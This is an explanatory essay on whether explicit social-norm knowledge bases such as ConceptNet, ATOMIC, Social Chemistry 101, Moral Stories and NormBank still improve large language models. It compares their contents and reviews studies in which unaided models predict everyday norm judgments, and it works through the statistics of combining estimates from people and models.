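# Do explicit norm knowledge bases still add anything to large language models?

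## Norms, knowledge bases and language models

A norm knowledge base is a written, searchable collection of statements about what people expect, approve or disapprove of in given situations. A typical entry reads "It is rude to interrupt". Between 2017 and 2023 researchers built several large ones, including Social Chemistry 101, whose basic entry is a one-sentence judgment called a rule of thumb. Language software of that period had little information about everyday manners, which a collection could supply. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many of the same questions without a collection, so it is unclear whether the collections still add anything.

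### What people do and what they approve of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) defines social norms as the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies. These rules extend well beyond morality. Another entry, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), lists rules against theft and breaking promises alongside rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk. Some norms apply to everyone, others only to people in a certain role. People maintain them by correcting, gossiping about or avoiding those who break them.

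*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most others do, from injunctive norms, what most others approve or disapprove of. In a shared office kitchen, for example, most people may leave their dirty mugs in the sink even though most also disapprove of it. In the paper's first experiment, 139 hospital visitors returned to their cars and found a handbill under the windshield wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the parking garage or strewn it with litter. In the littered garage, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one, although the general disapproval of littering was the same in both. When an accomplice first drew visitors' attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of them, the rates were 54% in the littered garage and 6% in the clean one.

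FORRT's teaching chapter *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication that again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering. The one difference from the original was that a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm, whereas Cialdini and colleagues had predicted that it would make them litter less. The distinction between what people do and what they approve of still holds, and it matters for anyone compiling norms. "People leave mugs in the sink" and "It is rude to leave mugs in the sink" can both be true of one office, and a system that confuses them will give bad advice.

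Social norms also depend on what people believe about each other. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore a common habit but not a social norm, since people do it regardless of what their neighbors do. Beliefs about others can also be wrong. In one set of interviews, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The content of a norm knowledge base therefore depends a good deal on whether its builders asked contributors for their own opinions or for their beliefs about what others think.

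### A norm on paper and a norm in the weights

The mug norm can be recorded as a written entry: "It is rude to use a colleague's personal mug without asking." Anyone can read the entry, dispute it or delete it. People can also follow the norm without ever putting it into words. Someone who has worked in the office for ten years never takes the blue mug, but might need a moment to explain why. A language model is more like that person. Its training text included many stories about offices and borrowed things. What it retains of them is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight contains the mug rule.

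*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats people as predictors that work much like language models, and bases its theory of human conduct on the contrast between explicit and implicit norms. Explicit norms are those that people can state precisely in ordinary language, like laws and proverbs, and they affect behavior only when someone calls them to mind. Implicit norms are stored in the predictor's weights. People who share a culture agree on how far apart to stand in conversation, for example, but cannot state the rule. Repetition gradually turns explicit norms into implicit ones. Where the two conflict, Leibo and colleagues expect the implicit norm to prevail, and they point to a parallel in machines, where changing a model's weights alters its behavior more robustly than instructing it in words. If that holds for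 norms, a written entry that contradicts a model's training may have little effect. The theory is about people, though, so the parallel is only a reason to test this in language models.

Writing a norm down also makes it less flexible. The mug rule has exceptions for guest mugs, for the mug of someone who left last year, and for offices where everything in the cupboard is communal. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms arise among simulated agents, describes explicit rules as precise but rigid, and unwritten norms as wider in reach and able to adapt. A knowledge base entry makes an unwritten norm explicit, so people can check it more easily, but it applies in fewer situations.

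### Four technical terms

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "Taking a colleague's mug without asking is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, presumably a high one to "rude" and a low one to "Tuesday". The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are values set in pretraining. During pretraining, the model predicts each word of an enormous body of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction to the weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these trained values, and its training text ran to more than 15 trillion words and word-parts. The text that a user submits is called the prompt, and answering it does not change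 the weights. In this section, an "unaided model" is a model that answers from its trained weights with no norms added to its prompt.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. In instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to instructions, often from tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. A developer who wants to fine-tune on a norm knowledge base turns its entries into instruction-response pairs, for example by pairing a description of someone reaching for the blue mug with the judgment. The model doesn't need the knowledge base after training, but nobody can trace a given answer to a specific entry because the entries' content has merged with everything else in the weights.

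A knowledge graph is a knowledge base that stores items as nodes and links them by named relations. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines it as G = {E, R, F}, where E is a set of entities, R a set of relations and F a set of facts. Each fact is a triple (h, r, t) of head, relation and tail. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, links a knife to cutting through the relation "used for". The mug norm could become (taking a colleague's mug, is judged, rude). That triple has no separate place for "without asking" or for the office where the rule applies, so the builder has to put both into the head or leave them out. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that triples are awkward, or not expressive enough, for general-purpose knowledge. Many norm collections store their entries as plain sentences rather than as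 graphs.

Retrieval-augmented generation changes a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. In the basic version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a search program takes the user's question q and returns the most relevant passages from a collection, R(q). The model then answers from a prompt that combines those passages with the question. An unaided model draws each word x<sub>i</sub> from p(x<sub>i</sub> | q, x<sub><i</sub>), where x<sub><i</sub> stands for the words it has already produced, and the augmented model draws it from p(x<sub>i</sub> | R(q), q, x<sub><i</sub>). The answer therefore depends on which passages the search returns. Older search methods compare word counts, so a question about a drinking mug can return an entry that uses "mug" to mean "rob". Newer methods compare embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near each other, but they can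 also return irrelevant or wrong passages.

### How the collections came into doubt

The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat founded in 1984, produced the first large database of common sense. In 1995 Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday knowledge, and predicted that experience would answer the question. Chaudhri and colleagues, reporting on a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, consider it still open. They grant that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but they object that this knowledge is mostly implicit, so nobody can guarantee when or how a model will use it.

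Early language models could answer some factual questions from their weights alone. Jurafsky and Martin recount that the models at first did less well than systems built for the purpose but soon surpassed them. The title of a 2025 paper, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, suggests that something similar has happened with norms. Norm collections were built to fill a gap in the models, and much of that gap has since closed, so their usefulness now has to be demonstrated.

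Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that norms shift too fast, and differ too much between communities, for pretrained knowledge to keep track of them. That seems right, but written collections have the same problem, since one finished in 2021 records norms as they were then. Their advantage is that an editor can correct an entry quickly, without retraining a model.

### What "adding something" could mean

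The plainest sense is accuracy: with the knowledge base, the model gives more correct answers about what people expect. Most experiments measure this.

A knowledge base could also help with the groups and places that a model handles badly. Jurafsky and Martin note that people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, which skews models' output toward their perspectives. A model may be reliable on kitchen etiquette in Chicago but not in Dhaka. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If 95 of 100 test questions concern American offices, correcting every error on the other five raises the total by at most five points. Whether a collection helps here depends on its coverage, the share of the situations, groups and places in question for which it has a relevant entry, so one with the same American tilt as the training text will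 not help in Dhaka.

A separate issue is auditability, the degree to which an outsider can find out which norms a system relied on, where they came from and how to change them. Chaudhri and colleagues want every piece of knowledge in a future resource to carry a record of its origin, and a retrieval system can show users the passage it found. An employer might value that even if the answers got no better, because staff can contest a rule about mugs if they can see it. But showing a norm doesn't prove that the system used it. Leibo and colleagues observe that people often find reasons for their conduct only afterwards, and a model could likewise print the mug rule beneath an answer that its weights would have produced anyway. The audit trail is useful only if there is faithful use, meaning that the norm shown as the reason did affect the output.

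### A four-way comparison

Measuring a gain in accuracy requires a baseline. The cleanest design is to ask the same model the same questions four times, changing only the norms in the prompt.

| Condition | Norms in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | None | U |
| Retrieved norms | Whatever a search of the knowledge base returns | R |
| Supplied norm | The applicable norm, which the experimenter picks | S |
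| Generated norms | Norms that a model writes for the situation | G |

R − U is what the knowledge base adds in practice. S − U estimates what it could add if the search never failed and no entry were missing, and S − R is the part lost to failed searches and missing entries. R − G bears most directly on whether the knowledge base is still needed, because a norm generator writes the relevant norms instead of looking them up and so needs no knowledge base when the question arrives. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) uses part of this design. It tests models on a description of a scene, then again with the expected norms listed in the prompt.

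Each difference needs careful interpretation. S − U can overstate the value of knowledge bases, because stating the norm may come close to stating the answer. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a newcomer has to work out a group's rules by watching, and they note that telling it the rule would reduce the task to following an instruction. R − U can mislead because retrieved norms might help just by showing what kind of answer the task calls for. According to Jurafsky and Martin, worked examples in a prompt sometimes improve a model's answers even when the examples are wrong, apparently for this reason. A careful experimenter therefore also tries irrelevant norms of the same length. The interpretation of G depends on how the generator learned to write norms. A generator that developers fine-tuned on Social Chemistry 101 owes part of its score to that collection, so even if it beats retrieval,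 the collection has still contributed during training.

The same four scores can give evidence about coverage if the experimenter calculates them separately for each group or place. Auditability needs a different test, in which the experimenter rewrites the mug entry to permit borrowing, asks the question again, and checks whether the answer changes.

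## What the main norm resources contain

The result of any such test depends on what is in the collection, and the best-known collections differ a great deal. Researchers often group ConceptNet and ATOMIC with the norm resources, although few of their entries state what is right or acceptable. A scene from Moral Stories, one of the collections below, helps show the differences. James wants to eat lunch at his desk in an open-plan office while he finishes a project. He goes out and buys a curry, and the smell annoys the colleagues who sit near him. The entries that put this scene into the other collections' formats are invented illustrations.

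### ConceptNet: words and objects

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected simple statements about the world from the public. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases. Of these links, 18.1 million come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. The rest come from the Open Mind project, from online games that gather common knowledge from their players, and from several existing databases, including a free portion of Cyc.

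Each link is a triple that uses one of 36 relations, such as "is a", "part of", "used for" and "synonym", and has a weight for the strength of the assertion. James's lunch might become (curry, has property, strong-smelling) and (desk, at location, office). A program could use these triples to infer that there is something strong-smelling in a workplace. But none of the 36 relations means "is acceptable" or "is frowned upon", so anyone recording the norm would have to force it into a general-purpose relation, as in (eating curry at a desk, has property, rude). The nodes are also ambiguous, since every meaning of "lead" can share a single node.

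Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, examined the 3.4 million English triples in a slightly later version and found that 90% were either taxonomic, like "a mango is a fruit", or lexical, like pairs of synonyms. They wanted only common sense about human experience, so they filtered the triples in several rounds and kept 172,000, or about 5%. Five relations kept their original meaning. They cover where things are, what properties they have, what they can do, and what people want or do not want. This information is useful background for a norm, but very little of it is normative.

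### ATOMIC: causes and effects

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built *ATOMIC* from 24,313 short event phrases, which they collected from stories, books and lists of idioms. They replaced the people in the phrases with variables, as in "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered questions about each event in their own words. Sap and colleagues asked people because extracting the answers from existing text runs into reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what everyone knows. Language models also learn from existing text, which is one reason to think that a collection like *ATOMIC* might contain something they lack.

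The answers fall under nine if-then relations, which link the event to something that is probably true if it happens. In a relation's name, "x" refers to the person who acts and "o" to others.

| Relation | What it records | Entry in ATOMIC | James's curry (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X does it | X makes Y's coffee: to be helpful | To work through lunch |
| xNeed | What X has to do first | X makes Y's coffee: put coffee in the filter | Walk to the takeaway |
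| xAttr | How X comes across | X makes Y's coffee: helpful, deferential | Inconsiderate |
| xEffect | What happens to X | X makes Y's coffee: gets thanked | Gets a dirty look |
| xWant | What X wants to do next | X makes Y's coffee: add cream and sugar | Finish the project |
| xReact | How X feels | X pays Y a compliment: good | Full |
| oReact | How others feel | X pays Y a compliment: flattered | Annoyed |
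| oEffect | What happens to others | X pays Y a compliment: Y smiles | Lose their concentration |
| oWant | What others want to do next | X pays Y a compliment: return it | Ask James to eat elsewhere |

For each relation, up to three workers gave up to four answers per event, which produced 877,108 triples. Other workers then judged a sample of the answers and accepted 86.2% as valid.

The last column of the table contains most of the elements of a norm, since colleagues are annoyed, they want James to stop, and he seems inconsiderate. A reader can infer that people disapprove of curry at a desk, but ATOMIC doesn't state this. Colleagues would be just as annoyed if James told them the project was late, even though telling them would be the right thing to do. ATOMIC's entries predict what happens after an action, and people often react badly to acceptable actions and well to unacceptable ones.

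The ATOMIC relation closest to a norm is xAttr, which records how a person comes across. Someone who calls the police, for instance, is described as "lawful" and "responsible", words that carry approval. xAttr triples make up about 16% of ATOMIC, but many describe moods or traits with no moral side, and they describe the person without judging the act. Of the nine relations, xAttr had the lowest share of valid answers, 78%, compared with 95% for how X feels. People seem to agree less about how an action makes someone look than about how it makes that person feel.

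ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues' successor to ATOMIC, has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. About 69% of the triples belong to the original nine relations, and most of those come from ATOMIC itself. The rest describe objects and the order of events. They include the filtered ConceptNet triples and two large new sets written by crowdworkers, one on what people use objects for and one on what can get in the way of an event. The second set, which makes up the HinderedBy relation, has 106,658 entries. In a typical entry, an allergy to cats may stop someone from adopting a cat. For James, an entry might read "X eats curry at X's desk, hindered by: the office bans food at desks". A rule can therefore appear in ATOMIC 2020, but only as an obstacle, recorded in the same way as an allergy or a closed restaurant.

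Hwang and colleagues also compared the graphs' accuracy by having three workers rate each of 3,000 random triples per graph as often true, sometimes true, far-fetched or invalid. By majority vote, the workers accepted 91.3% of the triples from ATOMIC 2020, 88.5% of those from ATOMIC and 88.6% of those from the common-sense part of ConceptNet. The difference between the two versions of ATOMIC was not statistically significant, and agreement among raters was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are good scores, but they measure whether a statement is likely to be true, and a statement such as "bread is made of dough" can pass that test without having any bearing on how people should behave.

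The original ATOMIC and ConceptNet graphs hardly overlap, with only about 0.1% of ATOMIC's triples having a match in the common-sense part of ConceptNet. We can therefore infer little about one graph from whether the other helps a language model, and neither result would settle whether written norms help.

### Social Chemistry 101: judgments of actions

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) covers norms in the full sense. It starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 are titles of posts from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 come from another Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. A further 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 are sentences from a set of short, mostly uneventful stories. About 70% of the situations therefore come from people with something to confess, a quarrel to settle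 or a problem to solve, and ordinary conduct that nobody argues about makes up a smaller share.

The project's 137 crowdworkers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining the basics of good behavior to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 rules, of which 260,000 are distinct. Every rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, make sense to someone who had not seen the situation, and be neither too specific nor too vague. Under the guidelines, if the situation is about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, a rule about last Tuesday is too specific, "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague, and "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" is acceptable.

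For James, a worker might write "It's rude to eat strong-smelling food in a shared office". Workers then broke each rule down into 12 attributes. The table shows the main ones, with possible values for this invented rule.

| Attribute | Possible values | Value for the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Morality or ethics, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | Social norm |
| Moral foundation | Care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, sanctity/degradation | Care/harm |
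| Judgment of the action | Five steps from very bad to very good | Bad |
| Expected agreement | Five bands from almost no one to over 90% of people | 75–90% |
| Legality | Illegal, illegal but often tolerated, legal | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure against |

The moral foundations come from a theory in social psychology that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. A worker could choose several foundations for one rule, or none. The remaining attributes mostly tie the rule to the situation, for example by recording whom it applies to and whether that person is actually doing what the rule describes.

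Several of these attributes record distinctions that a bare sentence would lose. For example, coughing without covering one's mouth is legal, but a separate label can show that people disapprove of it. Workers also recorded the judgment that the rule's author intended, even if they disagreed with it, and then separately estimated how many people would share it. A contested opinion can therefore stay in the collection, labeled as contested. But workers' estimates of what other people believe can be badly wrong, as the landlords' guesses about one another were.

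Forbes and colleagues say cultural pressure corresponds to descriptive norms, by which they mean what people feel socially influenced to do. Cialdini and colleagues used the term for what most people do. Under Cialdini's definition, cultural pressure is closer to an injunctive norm, which concerns what people approve of. No attribute in Social Chemistry 101 records how common a behavior is, for example how many office workers eat curry at their desks.

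The quality checks focused on the workers. They had to pass a quiz and a manual review of sample rules, and all their early work was reviewed before they joined the main group. Forbes and colleagues then spot-checked the main group's rules in every batch. Workers also flagged 2% of the rules as confusing, vague or poor. These checks show that the rules are mostly clear and well formed, but not that people in general accept them.

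Later users of Social Chemistry do not always keep its detail. *TrustGPT* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a set of safety tests for language models, reduces each entry it uses to an action and a judgment, and collapses dozens of labels into "it's good", "it's okay" and "it's wrong". A model that fails such a test has disagreed with one worker's judgment, and the test leaves out the estimate of how many people would share that judgment.

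### Moral Stories: two ways to reach a goal

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) takes its norms from the "morality or ethics" and "social norm" categories of Social Chemistry 101, leaving out rules that were controversial or neutral. Crowdworkers saw three rules at a time, picked one and wrote a story about it. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions must achieve the intention.

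In the story of James, for example, the norm is "You should be respectful of others at work", the situation is lunchtime in the open-plan office, and the intention is to eat at his desk while he finishes the project. In the moral version he goes out for a salad, and everyone gets their work done. In the immoral version he buys a curry from an Indian takeout, and the smell annoys and disrupts his co-workers.

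The strength of this format is that it links a general norm to a particular act. The sentence about respect doesn't mention food, so the story supplies the missing step. But that step may rest on one writer's opinion. People in plenty of offices would see nothing disrespectful in a curry, and some would find it insulting that the story makes Indian food the wrong choice. The entry has no field for that disagreement. The Social Chemistry rule behind the story may have an agreement estimate, but the estimate applies to being respectful at work, which hardly anyone disputes, and not to the verdict on curry.

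The writers produced about 14,000 stories, of which 12,000 remained after validation. Emelin and colleagues also told the writers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing actions, so that a program could not identify the immoral one from its vocabulary. The consequences made it easier to identify, though. A language model trained to separate moral from immoral actions was right 98–99% of the time when given only the action and its consequence, without the norm or situation, because writers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones. Emelin and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects reality, and there are exceptions, such as the interrogator who treats a suspect with respect and learns nothing. Even so, the consequences are best read as part of the moral and not as forecasts. ATOMIC, which asked several people for likely outcomes, is a better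 source for what usually happens after an action.

### NormBank: the same behavior in different contexts

The first four collections mostly attach a verdict or an outcome to a behavior. NormBank starts with a behavior and asks when the verdict changes. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, borrowed its structure from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a stage performance. Each entry describes a scene using a setting, such as a restaurant, and constraints of four kinds:

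- the environment, such as the time of day, the noise level or the country;
- a person's role, such as customer or waiter;
- a person's attributes, such as age or religion;
- other behavior that goes on at the same time.

The 129 settings came from ConceptNet and a collection of annotated film clips. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, generated candidate roles and behaviors for each setting. Crowdworkers in the United States then wrote the norms by describing contexts in which each behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. They built these contexts by joining constraints with AND and OR. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from a dentist, and also from a patient who is checking in. The crowdworkers produced 155,423 norms, with an average of 2.63 constraints each.

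In this format, "eat curry" in the setting "office" might have three invented entries:

- unexpected, if the person's role is "employee" AND the environment is "open plan" AND "crowded";
- okay, if the person's role is "employee" AND the environment is "nearly empty";
- expected, if the person's role is "guest" AND the person's behavior is "attending a team lunch".

Unlike the resources described so far, NormBank can record that the curry is a problem because of where James sits and who is nearby. This matters because norms do not combine simply. Ziems and colleagues point out that a waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while they work, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. A program that combined the two general rules would get this case wrong, whereas NormBank can record the exception directly.

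The quality figures are less encouraging. Workers had to pass a test, and the researchers gave individual feedback on 2,502 trial tasks and later ran three audits of 250 annotations each. Yet when other people assessed a sample of the finished entries, the majority judged only 55% fully correct. They found 82.5% sensible, meaning that all the constraints could hold at once, and 72.9% normative, meaning that the constraints reflected a human rule or expectation. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements over correctness to differences in what people know and believe, which is plausible. For example, one worker wrote that honoring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. The 55% is also not directly comparable with ATOMIC's 86.2%, because an entry with several constraints gives people more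 to dispute than a triple does. Still, 55% is low for a collection that a program might consult as a reference.

Another problem is that NormBank's labels merge the injunctive and descriptive norms that the littering experiments separated. "Expected" covers both behavior that duty requires and behavior that is just very likely, and "unexpected" covers both what is taboo and what is just rare. Either label would be defensible for the dirty mugs in the office sink. Ziems and colleagues intend the collection to describe observable social life, and their data use agreement requires users to confirm that they understand it is not a source of advice. A developer who wants an assistant to advise James about his lunch would be using NormBank for a purpose its builders warn against.

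### Exceptions, conflicts and norm holders

Only NormBank has a systematic way to record exceptions. Writers can put a condition into a Social Chemistry rule, such as "usually OK" or "unless everyone is eating", but only as part of the sentence, and they are discouraged from doing so by the instruction to keep rules general. Moral Stories gives one acceptable and one unacceptable action and leaves open the cases between them, such as a curry with the lid on. Even NormBank can only list the exceptions that someone thought of. Ziems and colleagues concede that some situations need more constraints, or more complicated logic, than a person can reasonably write down.

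Conflicts between norms are harder still. Forbes and colleagues give the example of someone who punches a friend for stealing. Their rules for this case include "it is unacceptable to injure a person", "people should not steal", and "it is okay to want revenge". All of these seem reasonable, and the collection deliberately keeps such conflicts because they create dilemmas. But it has no field for which rule should prevail. The strength of the judgment might serve as a rough guide, since "very bad" presumably outweighs "bad", though Forbes and colleagues did not design it as a ranking. NormBank also lacks a way to settle conflicts. If the office is nearly empty but a client is visiting, one entry might allow the curry and another rule it out. Moral Stories avoids the issue by assigning one norm to each story.

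The entries also leave unclear whose norm they record. "It's rude to eat strong-smelling food in a shared office" could be the view of office workers in general, of one company, or of the person who wrote it. Social Chemistry's agreement estimate gives a percentage of "people" without specifying which people. NormBank's attributes describe the person who acts, not the people who judge. An entry can state that the person eating is a Hindu employee over 60 without stating whether her colleagues, her family or a stranger in another state finds her lunch unexpected. The country constraint comes closest to identifying who judges, and Ziems and colleagues call it a proxy for regional differences, but the entries that use it still come from workers in the United States.

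These omissions limit what the collections can do for a language model. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that a new resource should emphasize the context in which each piece of knowledge applies, since most knowledge is not universally true. By that standard, ConceptNet and ATOMIC fall well short. Social Chemistry 101 records attitudes in some detail but little context, while NormBank records context in detail but attitudes only imprecisely. A user could try to combine the collections, for example by adding NormBank's constraints to Social Chemistry's judgments, but this would take a lot of work because the two divide up behavior differently and different workers produced them.

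### Maintenance and availability in 2026

ConceptNet is the only one of the six that its developers ran as a continuing service, with a searchable website and an interface that programs could query. Its last major version appears to be 5.8, from 2020. ConceptNet's blog describes the separation of Indonesian from Malay as that version's largest data change. According to KMWorld's *ConceptNet continues to improve natural language understanding in latest update*, the developers also filtered out hateful terms that had come in from Wiktionary without their context. Robyn Speer, who led the work, said the changes were largely about making the graph easier to maintain. There is little sign of later development. An undated third-party listing, awesome.facts.dev's *conceptnet5*, shows no change to the code for more than two years. The data can outlast the service because the project's wiki offers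 downloads and encourages people to copy ConceptNet and put it to new uses.

The other five were one-time releases that accompanied research papers. Sap and colleagues posted ATOMIC on a university web page, and Hwang and colleagues later folded it into ATOMIC 2020. Forbes and colleagues gave Social Chemistry 101 its own page, while Moral Stories and NormBank went onto GitHub. It is unconfirmed whether all these addresses still work in late 2026, so a researcher who depends on one of the collections would be wise to keep a copy. The lack of updates matters more than the web addresses. Written entries are easy to correct, but that helps only if someone is there to edit them. Ziems and colleagues, whose workers wrote NormBank's entries in 2022, state that they have no data on how quickly it will become unreliable as real norms change.

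## What language models know about norms without a knowledge base

In 2020, Hwang and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrote less accurate statements of everyday knowledge than a much smaller model trained on ATOMIC 2020. By 2025, several unaided models came closer to the average American judgment of everyday behavior than almost any individual American did. The main evidence is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, in which Pontus Strimling and three colleagues compared four models with 555 people.

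### Predicting the average judgment

Strimling and colleagues paired 37 behaviors, such as crying or talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023 they recruited 555 Americans online, balanced by gender, age, political views and education. Each person rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario's average rating served as its correct answer.

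The models had a slightly different task. The prompt asked them to estimate the average rating that Americans would give, to two decimals, and the researchers averaged five answers per scenario. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |estimate − average human rating|

A model's sum covers all 555 scenarios, and a person's covers the 50 they rated. People rated drinking water at a job interview 5.39 on average, for example. GPT-4.5 estimated 7.85, an error of 2.46, while a person who answered 5 would have been off by 0.39.

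| Model | Mean absolute error | People it outperformed | People it outperformed after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5, the first model tested, had a smaller error than any of the 555 participants. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios (R² = 0.89). The other three models took the same test in August 2025. GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, but a larger average error than GPT-4.5, so its estimates tracked the differences between scenarios slightly better but were further from the average ratings themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest R², at 0.82, and often gave the same few values, such as 4.25 and 6.75.

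People could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage, so the last column of the table shows the results with the models' estimates rounded too. GPT-4.5 still beat 553 people. Strimling and colleagues also compared each person with the models on only the scenarios that person had rated, in case some people had been given harder ones, and got almost the same result.

A bigger difference is that people gave their own opinion, while the models predicted everyone's. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cursing on a bus, but knows that most people disagree, loses points for answering honestly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. This is only partly convincing, because people's own views can differ a lot from what they believe others think, as the landlords' did.

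It is also less surprising that a model beats individuals when a great many people wrote its training text. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites the idea that a model is therefore a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". On that view, Strimling and colleagues compared a summary of a crowd with one person at a time.

The models' mistakes were sometimes large. People rated reading in church 6.43 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the model treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, against a human average of 4.00. This may be because "mumble" usually sounds negative, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. All four also rated kissing at the movies as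 more acceptable than people did, possibly because films and novels often depict it and rarely depict anyone complaining.

### Why people can still improve the estimate

A 2026 preprint from the same research group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, tested six models and 320 people on the same 555 scenarios. This time the people also had to estimate the population average, which removes the main objection to the first study. They still did much worse than the models, often choosing an extreme answer as if each behavior were simply right or wrong.

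More important for knowledge bases, the preprint also reports that the models made similar errors, both across repeated runs of one model and across different models, so averaging their estimates helped little. Averaging people's estimates helped dramatically because their errors differed from person to person. Combining people with models gave substantially better estimates than either group alone.

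Some simple statistics explain why. Suppose two estimates of the same rating are right on average, with errors whose standard deviations (a measure of their typical size) are σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the error in the average of the two estimates is then

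(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + 2ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>) / 4

If both errors have the same standard deviation σ, this simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated and does not reduce it when they are perfectly correlated. In the first study, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

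The example below uses the highest of these correlations, 0.6. It assumes that each model has an error of 1 point and each person an error of 2 points, and that people's errors are unrelated to one another and to the models' errors.

| Estimate | Variance of the error | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.00 |
| One person | 4 | 2.00 |
| Two models, averaged | (1 + 1 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
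| One model and one person, averaged | (1 + 4) / 4 = 1.25 | 1.12 |
| One model weighted 80%, one person weighted 20% | 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Four people, averaged | 4 / 4 = 1 | 1.00 |
| One model averaged with the average of four people | (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50 | 0.71 |

Adding one person at equal weight makes the estimate worse, but giving that person a fifth of the weight helps as much as adding a second model whose errors are half the size of the person's. Four people together are as accurate as the model, and combining them with it reduces the error to 0.71. Adding more models can't reduce the error that far, because the variance of an average of many such models never falls below ρσ², which here means an error of 0.77. A less similar second model would help more, reducing the error to 0.80 at the lowest measured correlation, 0.29.

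The real figures are similar in size. In the first study, each average rating came from several dozen ratings and the median standard error was 0.32, which implies that individual ratings varied by about 2 points around the average. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the average of about six people's ratings would have been as accurate as GPT-4.5. The model could therefore be more accurate than each of the 555 participants but less accurate than the average of ten of them.

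Averaging removes only the errors that people do not share. If most people underestimate how tolerant others are, a larger sample will not correct the mistake. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which concerns a different task, predicting the results of neuroscience studies, gives two conditions under which people can improve on a more accurate model: both must be more accurate when they are more confident, and they must make different mistakes. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), mixed crowds of people and models also outperformed either alone on headlines likely to provoke bias.

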